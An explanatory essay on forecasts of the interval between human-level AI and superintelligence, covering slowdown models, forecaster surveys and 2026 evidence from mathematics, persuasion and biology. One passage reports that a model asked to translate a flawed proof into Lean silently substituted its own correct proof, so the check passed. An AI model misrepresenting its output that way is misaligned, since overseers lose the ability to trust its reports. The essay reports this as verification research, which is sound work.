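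One of their stages runs from an AI that can do the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and in many copies, to one vastly better at AI research. They estimate that humans alone would need 19 years to complete this stage, and that AI would speed up the research 25-fold at its start and 250-fold by its end. The stage would take nine months at a constant 25-fold speed-up and about four weeks at a constant 250-fold. If the speed-up grows by the same percentage with each equal step of progress, Ord's integral gives 0.3 years, which is also the median from their simulation.

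These distances are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the 19-year stage runs from 2.3 to 380 years. For the next stage, which ends with an AI vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task, their median is 95 human-only years and the range is 2.4 to a million. They say the forecast relies heavily on intuition. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since replaced it.

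Greenblatt tries to measure the distance in human terms using two scales, and the result depends heavily on which one he uses. He suggests that each tenfold increase in effective compute could move an AI up 20-fold in the ranking of a profession, such as from 20th best to best. Alternatively, it could add about 1.2 standard deviations of ability (a standard deviation measures how widely people's abilities vary). On both scales, the same increase also allows three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast.

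In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. If superintelligence means being six standard deviations better than that person, an AI that starts just below the best person would need about six tenfold increases in effective compute to reach it on Greenblatt's standard-deviation scale. On his ranking scale, it would need about 17 if ability follows a normal curve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year, so this would take about six years on the first scale and 17 on the second.

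Greenblatt prefers standard deviations overall. He thinks rankings understate the pace of progress far beyond the human range, so 17 is probably too high. But he expects rankings to be more accurate near the best humans, so standard deviations may overstate the pace where the slowdown should begin. He calls the error bars on his estimate huge.

### Why the scale affects the slowdown

Researchers have no scale of intelligence on which equal steps are known to be equally large. Ord illustrates the problem with Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, but Elo is logarithmic in the odds of winning, so those odds have grown exponentially.

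A slowdown can therefore show up on one scale and not on another. An advantage of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of 10:1. If a program gains 400 points in one year and then 100 a year, its progress in Elo slows to a quarter of its earlier rate (s = 1/4). Against a fixed opponent that was its equal at the start, its odds of winning rise from 1:1 to 10:1 in the fast year, then to about 18:1 after one slow year and 32:1 after two. The odds rise by about 14 in the second slow year, compared with 9 in the fast year, so measured by odds the program is then improving faster than it did before the slowdown.

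The choice of scale doesn't affect when the program first reaches a given strength. Likewise, if people define AGI and superintelligence by what a system can do, the time between them is the same on any scale. The scale does affect how much of that time they attribute to distance and how much to a slowdown, so an estimate of s means little without the scale used to measure it.

### Progress in jumps

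AI also improves in jumps, because developers release one model and then spend months building the next. Ord calls the time taken by one turn of the self-improvement loop the generation time. If building a new generation takes six months, the interval between AGI and superintelligence can't be 0.8 years. The first generation after AGI would fall short of superintelligence, which would arrive with the second, a full year after AGI. Rounding up to a whole number of generations makes little difference to an eight-year interval.

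Luck can matter more over longer intervals. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) replaces smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times. In an invented example, superintelligence requires three major discoveries, made one after another, each taking two years and eight months on average. The average interval is still eight years, as in the simple model. But if each discovery is equally likely to come at any moment, there is about a 19% chance that all three arrive within four years, and a 17% chance that they take more than 12.

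## How long forecasters expect the interval to be

Published estimates of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence range from a few months to several decades. However, most forecasters measure from a different milestone, such as an AI that can replace a company's programmers. Their estimates often depend more on chips and money than on whether AI still has more skilled humans to copy.

### A survey from before language models

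In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked about the interval directly. They polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They defined human-level AI as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and told respondents to assume that it would exist at some point. Respondents then gave the probability that machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within two years of that point, and within 30 years.

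| Group | Replies | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| All respondents | 170 | 10% | 75% |

The overall median probability of superintelligence within 30 years depends heavily on respondents from the AGI conferences, who sent 42% of the replies and thought the field should aim for general AI. The most-cited authors gave it only even odds. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences from which the first two groups were drawn, so those respondents knew who was asking. They replied at much higher rates, 65% for the AGI conferences compared with 10% for the Greek association.

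Individual answers varied widely. The mean for 30 years was 62%, well below the median of 75%, so a fair number of respondents must have given low probabilities.

The survey covered only two dates, but we can estimate the years between them by assuming that superintelligence, if it has not yet arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year. A 75% chance within 30 years then means a 50% chance within 15 years and a 9% chance within two, very close to the 10% that respondents gave. The same assumption gives a 50% chance within nine years for the AGI-conference group and within 30 years for the most-cited authors, and their two-year answers fit about as well. These answers give no sign that experts expected either a burst of progress or a stall just after human-level AI.

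The survey's starting point, a *typical* worker, is low. Its endpoint is also fairly low, because "most professions" allows for some in which people remain ahead. The first choice lengthens the interval and the second shortens it, so it's hard to say how stricter definitions would change the answers.

Respondents who expected a long interval almost certainly had reasons other than today's slowdown argument, because language models trained on internet text did not yet exist in anything like their current form. When Müller and Bostrom asked which kinds of research would contribute most to human-level AI, 48% of respondents picked cognitive science and 40% picked neural networks (they could choose several).

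### The one-year estimate behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company that automates its own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. In the accompanying takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume the first milestone has been reached and estimate when the others would follow.

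| Milestone | Median date | 80% range | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the best human coder, but faster and in many copies | March 2027 (assumed) | None | March 2027 |
| Matches the best human AI researcher, but faster and in many copies | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
| Vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
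| Vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

The median forecasts for the first and last milestones are about 13 months apart, but the 80% range runs from three months to more than 70 years. The table has no row for AGI. If AGI means an AI as good as experts at nearly everything, it would come sometime after the first milestone, and the interval from AGI to the last milestone would be shorter than 13 months.

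The first stage, from coder to researcher, is where Kokotajlo and Lifland come closest to the slowdown argument, because research ideas are harder to check than code. They considered three possibilities:

- **No gap (15%).** The AI that matches the best coders turns out to match the best researchers too.
- **Missing training tasks (55%).** Developers have to build new tasks that teach research skills. Human engineers alone would need about two years, or five if the tasks take a lot more computing power.
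- **Missing science (30%).** The AI needs a new way of learning, for example from fewer examples or without clear right answers. Human researchers alone would need about five years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that AI would make research five times as fast at the start of this stage and 25 times as fast by its end. At those speeds, the five-year scientific problem would take at most a year, compared with more than three years if research were only 1.5 times as fast. They allowed for obstacles of the kind that the slowdown argument predicts, but expected AI assistance to overcome them quickly. FutureSearch's aggregate of four other forecasts had a median of 0.55 years for this stage, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3.

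The one-year figure also depends on the assumption that a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that most barriers to developing an AI researcher in 2027 would also have blocked the coder, so this assumption excludes many scenarios in which AI research is hard. Someone who expects the coder in 2035 therefore can't just add a year to get a date for superintelligence.

### Slower estimates from the same forecasters

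By December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, had replaced this forecast with a model whose median forecast is slower progress to superintelligence. The model starts from an "automated coder", an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. Lifland put the chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of that point at 30%, and within three years at 60%. The remaining 40% includes the possibility that AI never reaches superintelligence.

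Lifland's own judgement accounts for a good part of the 60%. The model alone gave a 26% chance that the interval would last at most one year and a 43% chance that it would last at most three, so its median was longer than three years. He raised both figures mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

The AI Futures Project now defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such an AI could do the automated coder's job, so AGI can't arrive much before the automated coder and would probably arrive after it. Lifland's 60% is therefore roughly a minimum for the chance that superintelligence arrives less than three years after AGI.

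Different assumptions set the length of each stage:

- From the automated coder to an AI that matches the best human researchers, the time depends on how much automated coding speeds up research. It also depends on how good the AI already is at "research taste", which means choosing experiments well and learning from them, and on how quickly that taste improves.
- From there to superintelligence, the time depends mostly on whether the AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median settings it doesn't, and successive doublings of research speed would take 20% longer each time if better taste were the only source of progress. They get faster in 38% of the simulations.

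The slowdown argument casts doubt on how the project estimated the improvement in taste. The project's forecasters looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various measures, when it was still catching up with people, and applied that rate to AI that is already better than any person. If progress slows at the human level, that rate is too high and the intervals they forecast are too short.

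The model also doesn't account separately for a shortage of training data, because it treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. Lifland gave this as one reason to expect the automated coder later than the model predicts. He thought unknown limitations and mistakes probably also pointed to slower progress after that, but he found the reasons to expect faster progress stronger.

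*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) revised the project's forecasting model again. Earlier versions assumed that a better algorithm improves the AI at once, but developers first have to train a new AI model with it. Including that training time made the predicted progress to superintelligence somewhat slower and reduced the chance of very fast progress.

Brendan Halstead, who first contributed forecasts in that update, also set limits by hand on the time between the automated coder and AGI. He applied a maximum of two, five or ten years in three-quarters of his simulations, because AI would probably speed up chip production as well. In a quarter of them he applied a minimum of six months, to allow for delays that a simplified model would miss. These limits don't apply to the interval after AGI, but they show how much these forecasts depend on judgement.

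Some experts have since said that superintelligence might arrive even earlier, as soon as 2027, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published by the news site Defense One on 19 November 2026. If AGI had not arrived by that date, superintelligence in 2027 would follow it by about 13 months at most. But "as soon as" describes the early end of what these experts think possible, and their median estimates could be years later.

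### The case for a decade or more

In their review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues describe three positions on how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. On the rapid view, automated research compresses years of progress into months or weeks. On the gradual view, the path to substantially superhuman AI takes years, and people can watch it happen. On the third view, which they call "persistent bottleneck", a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research and development from superintelligence. They don't say how likely each one is.

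People who expect a persistent bottleneck give two kinds of reason:

- Better algorithms get harder to find.
- Progress depends on hardware, data or theoretical insights that AI can't easily speed up. A new chip factory takes years to build, however clever its designers are.

Critics reply that this underestimates how much AI could accelerate research, and that very capable systems would find ways around a bottleneck. If chips are scarce, for example, automated researchers could switch to ideas that need fewer of them. That works only if enough such ideas exist, and nobody knows whether they do. The reply is also weaker when the bottleneck is data from slow events, such as a five-year medical trial.

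The decade in this view starts with automated research, which may come well before AGI. Suppose AI can do all research and development in 2030, matches experts at nearly everything in 2034, and becomes superintelligent in 2041. The bottleneck view would be right, since superintelligence comes 11 years after automated research, but the interval from AGI to superintelligence would be only seven years.

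Sarma and colleagues also describe a more pessimistic view of current methods, in which today's AI designs can't reach AGI or invent the designs that would, so progress has to wait for people to make the conceptual leaps. This would delay AGI, but its effect on the interval would depend on what people invent. A method that learns from experience as efficiently as a person might go straight past the human level, so the interval could be short even after a long wait for AGI.

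### Copying, hardware or regulation

None of these numerical forecasts is based mainly on AI running out of people to copy. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 30% case for missing science comes closest. In the bottleneck view, the need for new theoretical insights is similar to the abstraction barrier, and a shortage of data is relevant if no expert could supply the missing examples. The bottleneck view's other reasons would apply to any mature technology. The Second Thoughts post on "intermediate superintelligence" does predict a slowdown beyond the level of talented people, but it gives no probabilities.

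Hardware matters in every scenario forecast, but the forecasts make different assumptions about it. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that computing power for training would stop growing once the superhuman coder existed, which by itself should make their estimate too long. The newer AI Futures model lets it keep growing, which makes extremely long intervals less likely because more chips can sustain progress even when new ideas are scarce.

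In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AI progress would slow within a year or two, because developers had rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning from a low base and couldn't keep up that pace once reinforcement learning made up most of the cost of training. If that slowdown had happened to begin just as AI matched human experts, the timing alone would have fitted the slowdown argument.

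Forecasters have handled regulation inconsistently. The AI Futures Project's forecasters admitted in August 2026 that their documentation had implied their forecasts allowed for government action, while some of them were assuming there would be none. They now forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered pause after AGI wouldn't show that their forecast was wrong. Müller and Bostrom's question about the interval didn't rule out a pause, so their respondents may have allowed for one.

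*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down. The December 2027 date for superintelligence comes from the race ending.

### How well forecasters have done so far

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, compared forecasts, including his own, with about 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

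| What they were predicting | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
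| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though a full check could take years |

The last forecast is the median from a December 2024 survey in which AI Impacts, a research group, polled more than 1,000 AI researchers. Experts disagreed widely about this milestone. In a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

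The leaders of AI companies, by contrast, mostly expected progress slightly sooner than it came. Todd suggests that readers would have done pretty well to take the leaders' six-month predictions as meaning six to 18 months. By the AI Futures Project's own count, real progress has run at 70–90% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. At 75% of the predicted pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

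This record makes an early AGI more plausible, but it is much weaker evidence about the interval. If AGI and superintelligence both arrive ten years sooner than people thought, the gap between them stays the same. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. That shift is compatible with an interval of any length.

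Most of the surprises in the table also concern work that people can already do, and the largest are in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. If the slowdown argument is right, we should expect fast progress on these tasks. The September 2026 proof concerns a famous open problem, so there was no existing solution to copy. If the proof holds up, it is evidence against a slowdown in mathematics, though not necessarily in fields where answers are harder to check.

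The record should worry people who expect a slowdown in one respect. Todd explains that many of his forecasts were too low because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he wasn't sure the faster pace would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. People who expect a slowdown at human level are also predicting that a fast trend won't last. They have a more specific reason than Todd did, but forecasters who expected AI to slow down have recently done badly.

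These misses aren't independent, either. If AI improves faster than expected, test scores, task lengths and revenue all beat their forecasts, so the six rows are closer to one or two surprises than to six. Forecasters correctly predicted, however, that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. That fits the idea that change comes more slowly where it depends on organisations and the physical world.

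Nobody has yet scored a forecast of the interval, and skill at short-term prediction may not carry over to it. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured debate. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he didn't expect much evidence to emerge over the following year about how quickly AI would go from AGI to superintelligence. He thought disputes over how to model that speed mattered more than better measurements.

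The two forecasts could first be tested three years after AGI. If the yearly chance of superintelligence is constant, the 2012–13 survey implies about a 13% chance that it arrives by then, compared with at least 60% for Lifland. If it did arrive by then, the evidence would favour Lifland by more than four to one. If it didn't, the evidence would favour the survey by only about two to one, because Lifland also sees a substantial chance of a longer wait.

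## What systems at or above expert level show so far

AI has already caught up with experts in a few fields, so researchers can look for a slowdown there without waiting for AGI. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where AI has so far kept improving quickly after matching specialists. Little evidence comes from other fields, partly because the usual tests stop measuring progress at about the level where a slowdown should begin.

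### Why most tests can't show a slowdown

Most AI benchmarks work like exams. People write the questions and need to know the answers to mark them, so some expert can usually solve even the hardest question. A system that matches the best experts gets almost everything right, so a far better system can score only slightly higher. Researchers call a test *saturated* once the leading systems score near the maximum.

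Scores flatten as they approach the top, even if ability rises steadily. A common model of test scores is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(d − A))

where A is the system's ability and d is the difficulty of the test, measured on the same scale. In this invented example, ability starts four units below the difficulty of the test and rises by two units every year.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain since the year before |
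|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 10 points |
| 5 | 6 | 99.8% | Under 2 points |

Somebody who saw only the scores would conclude that progress slowed sharply after year 3, just as the system was catching up with the people who wrote the test. Progress is also hard to see at the bottom of the same curve. Todd says he underestimated AI partly because he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

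A test can measure progress beyond human experts if it doesn't rely on questions with known answers. For example, chess programs can play each other, and a computer can check a proof that no person had found.

### Solved and unsolved mathematics problems

Tier 4 is the hardest section of FrontierMath, a maths test from the research organisation Epoch AI, and consists of research-level problems with known answers. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. AI caught up very quickly on this kind of problem, but scores are now too close to 100% for Tier 4 to measure much further progress.

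*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI on unsolved math problems. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he picked the 68 that seemed most difficult and interesting. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It couldn't use the internet, but it had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

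Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The model disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, at a cost of $218, and proved another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with bigger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, three more than in the main run. Those three solutions each cost more than $300, so the standard budget would have excluded them. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 on the main run. Spending about eleven times as much to solve two and a half times as many problems suggests steep diminishing returns, though some of the money went on solving the same problems again.

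Adamczewski and Bloom also describe First Proof, a project that comes between these two tests. Mathematicians contributed problems they had solved in their own research but whose proofs they had never published. Expert referees then marked proofs by four AI systems.

| Test | What people knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The answer | Astra scored 97.6% |
| First Proof, second round | An unpublished proof | At least one AI answer passed on 7 of 10 problems |
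| FrontierMath Erdős, main run | No solution | Astra solved 2 of 68, other models none |

Open problems are, by definition, the ones that people have failed to solve. That selection alone could produce most of the drop, even though the results look like a limit at the human level.

Suppose mathematicians have worked on 1,000 problems and solved the 900 easiest. An AI exactly as capable as all of them together would solve the same 900, so it would score 100% on solved problems and 0% on open ones even if its progress hadn't slowed. If it then improved enough to solve the three easiest open problems, it would score 3% on the open ones. Real problems don't line up so neatly, since people have neglected some easy ones and an AI may have different strengths. Even so, 3% is impressive on problems that no human has solved, and we can't tell from that score alone whether progress has slowed.

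The requirement to use Lean also lowers scores. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a deep result that the written proof could cite. A model could find the right argument for one of Bloom's problems and still run out of money while formalising it.

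Progress on the same list is more useful for judging pace. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes solutions found with or without AI, but many came from a single OpenAI release in October. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August.

The rise from at most five solutions to well over a dozen in about two months doesn't look like a slowdown. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the new solutions came from a more capable model and didn't have to stay within Epoch AI's budget. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but in mathematics the gap now seems to have been a matter of months.

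### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (The Indian Express, *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*). Nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

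The figure of 4,000 matters because AI companies have often announced successes without saying how many problems they tried. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, described results on ten problems that had gone at least a decade without progress. OpenAI said each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

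If each of the 372 groups counts as one solved problem and every result is correct, the success rate is about 9%. This overstates the rate, because some results are only partial solutions. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Counting only those gives a rate of about 4%. We can't compare either rate with Astra's 3% on Bloom's list, because OpenAI chose its own problems, which may have been easier.

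Outside mathematicians have checked only a small part of the collection:

- OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error in one of them, on which the other two depended. It also revised 14 others.
- Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).
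- Some results would be major if they hold up. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, cites a count of 90 solutions to problems on a list of the top 500 in mathematics. One manuscript claims a much weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected to prime numbers. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich responded, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal".

Lean rules out most logical errors, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained about the August results. Because a model can write hundreds of papers in the time specialists need to understand one, this checking could become the bottleneck. The number of results that mathematicians accept and use could then grow slowly even while the models improve without slowing.

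OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). It released proofs that settle the Kakeya conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The third result is a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. Outsiders cannot yet count it as evidence, because OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

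### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that the equations give it an infinite speed after a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that a flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. About 10,000 AI agents, running an internal model more capable than Astra, worked together and found a proof in roughly 88 hours. Astra then wrote and verified a Lean version in another 17 hours.

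The agents had useful help from OpenAI's staff, who gave different groups different versions of the problem and moved agents onto it after seeing them solve a related one. The staff also used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, explained that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already laid out a method for making a fluid blow up by applying a carefully designed external force. The day before OpenAI's announcement, two other mathematicians had used that method, with help from AI, to produce a blowup in a fluid without friction. OpenAI's proof extended the method to fluids with friction. Nobody had done that before, so it is frontier progress, but people had already found the general approach.

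Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about whether unpublished work by outside mathematicians had played a part in the solution. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the other team's work before its release, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from that team's use of its products helped improve its models. If it did, some of the apparent discovery was another case of learning from experts.

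The official problem allows an external force on the fluid, but most specialists care about the case without one. Three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't work in that case. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the official problem is settled but the main one is still open.

Differences between the written proof and the Lean code have caused further confusion. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two versions prove some steps differently. For example, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker.

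Bastounis and colleagues also gave Astra an incorrect proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked it to translate that proof into Lean. Astra instead returned a correct proof of its own, so the Lean check passed even though the original argument was wrong. Likewise, a correct Lean proof of Navier–Stokes does not necessarily show that the paper is correct.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code supports the theorem itself. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Independent researchers were still reviewing the result in mid-October, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. The blowup result for a fluid with an external force therefore looks likely to be correct, even if parts of the written argument need correction.

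If it does, it is strong evidence against a ceiling at the human level in mathematics, but weaker evidence about speed. The effort reportedly used millions of dollars of computing, far more than the October results did, and spending much more on each problem can hide a slowdown.

### Persuasion and biology

Persuasion is a useful comparison because no computer can check whether an argument is "correct". *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a June preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are not capped at the human level, so this measure avoids the ceiling problem of written tests.

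The result shows that AI can surpass skilled professionals outside mathematics. AI was three times as effective as the professionals, but that figure doesn't show how quickly it gained the lead or how fast it is improving now. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several generations of models and see whether the gains shrink once AI is ahead.

The win could also come from pooling what people already know, which is consistent with the slowdown argument. An AI could win by always having the right fact ready, without discovering any persuasion technique that good canvassers don't already use.

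Persuasion also gives quick feedback, since a person either donates or doesn't, and a developer could collect thousands of results in a day. Feedback in biology is often much slower. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen disputes how much of the discovery was Claude's. The group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

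If the group is right, Claude may have started with much of the answer. Its contribution could still have been valuable, since a good collaborator often sees what results mean before the people who collected them do. But any estimate of how long the discovery took would then have to include the four years of research. Even on Anthropic's account, Claude only helped with the discovery, so the case can't tell us how fast AI would make discoveries in biology without people's earlier work to build on.

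### The steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Genewein and colleagues call this approach "benchmark stitching" and consider it a sound basis for extrapolation. The approach works because tests overlap. Suppose one model scores 90% on an easy test and 5% on a hard one, and its successor scores 99% and 50%. The hard test separates them much more clearly than the easy one, and researchers can use both sets of results to place the models on a common scale. When models get close to the maximum score on an old test, a harder one can replace it.

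The index shows no slowdown so far. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's September 2026 update reported a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a score of 166 for Astra, a rise of about 15 points a year.

This trend counts against the view that AI progress was already slowing as systems approached expert level. MIT FutureTech's *HyperAI* (2026) describes a study of thousands of real-world work tasks, which also found a smooth rise in AI ability.

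People on both sides of the slowdown argument would expect Epoch AI's index to rise steadily while AI is still catching up with experts. The index can't measure ability far above expert level as long as most of its tests have answers that experts know. Once leading models get nearly everything right, random errors can hide any further gains. On a test with 50 questions, the difference between 98% and 99.5% is less than one question. If the index later flattens, it could be because AI has slowed down or because Epoch AI has run out of hard enough tests.

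The index also averages over fields. Astra scores 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. The overall score could hide a slowdown in one field if progress in another sped up. Work with no good test, such as running a hospital, doesn't affect the score.

The index also doesn't account for the effort behind each gain. If developers had to triple their spending on every new model to keep gaining 15 points a year, the index would rise steadily until they ran out of money. It would rise just as steadily if each gain were getting cheaper.

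### How large a slowdown could still be

In mathematics, a severe slowdown is hard to reconcile with the progress AI made in autumn 2026. If AI had slowed to a quarter of its old pace, the progress it made on Bloom's list in two months would have taken about two weeks without the slowdown. That is possible, because OpenAI may have greatly increased the computing power behind its new model, and AI may have helped to build it. A smaller drop, such as the 50% longer steps in Forethought's illustration, would be easy to miss in such noisy data. People who expect a slowdown would also accept an exception most readily in mathematics, because computers can check the answers.

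If the preprint holds up, the persuasion result rules out a ceiling on AI persuasion at the level of human professionals. But AI could have improved at almost any pace after passing them, including a very slow one. The enzyme dispute doesn't limit how large a slowdown could be, because there is no agreement on how much of the discovery was new when Claude started.

Evidence is scarcest in the fields where the slowdown argument predicts the largest effect, such as hospital management and crop breeding. Researchers could give every new model the same list of unsolved problems and the same budget, then count the successes. But each answer might take several years to test, so they would have few results by the time the next model came out.

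## Whether automated AI research removes the slowdown

An AI that matches human experts at everything also matches them at AI research. Developers would gain an enormous research workforce at about the time AI can no longer improve by copying people. In work that computers can check, automated research could completely offset the slowdown at human level. It is less likely to do so in fields where real-world feedback is slow, because faster AI research doesn't speed up that feedback.

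The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. That doesn't follow if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them. But automated research could offset a slowdown without an explosion. If progress fell to a quarter of its old pace, a fourfold speed-up would restore it.

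### How much research labour automation adds

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate how large a workforce of AI researchers could be. They calculate that the computing power used to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. By comparison, they estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do AI software research of any kind, and most of them don't work on the most advanced systems. At the time, the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. As a rough estimate, they suggest that full automation could shorten this to a month or two, which would make software progress three to six times as fast.

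However, the first human-level AI may be very expensive to run. If it needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. If efficiency doubled every six months, that workforce would take a little over three years to grow a hundredfold, although the AIs' own research would shorten that time.

### The feedback equation

Ord starts from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

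dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

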